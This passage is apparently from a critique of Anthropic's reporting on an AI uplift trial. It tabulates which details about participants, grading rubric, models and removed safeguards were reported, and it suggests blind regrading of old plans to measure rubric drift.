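| Why they chose this way of measuring performance | What the score represents, but not why they chose this rubric | No |
| Whether experts helped design the task | Deloitte updated the rubric; nothing on the task itself | Partly |
| What counts as a "novice" | No definition | No |
| How they recruited participants | Through Sepal AI and Mercor | Yes |
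| Age, education and background in biology | Nothing | No |
| What a sample this small can and cannot show | Nothing | No |
| Steps against cheating and contamination | Nothing | No |
| Training in AI tools | No guidance given | Yes |
| Participants' earlier experience with AI | Nothing | No |
| Which models participants used | Both models named; Sonnet 4 snapshot described only as earlier | Partly |
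| Whether safeguards were on | Removed | Yes |
| Extra tools | Extended thinking and Research | Yes |

Anthropic reported four of the 14 items, partly reported three and left out seven. It described the model's side of the trial fairly well, but most of the missing items concern the participants. Without those details, readers can't tell whether the May participants resembled the February ones, or whether either group resembled the attackers in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic clearly acknowledged the limits of a written trial.

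Hong and colleagues published group sizes, success rates and p-values for a laboratory trial on a similarly sensitive subject, so secrecy does not explain most of the gaps in reporting.

The changing rubric is a harder problem, because Deloitte presumably has good reasons to improve it. Deloitte could mix some unlabeled old plans into each new batch for grading. If the old plans' scores changed, readers would know how much of a new multiple came from changes in grading. The regrading of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was apparently a step toward this.
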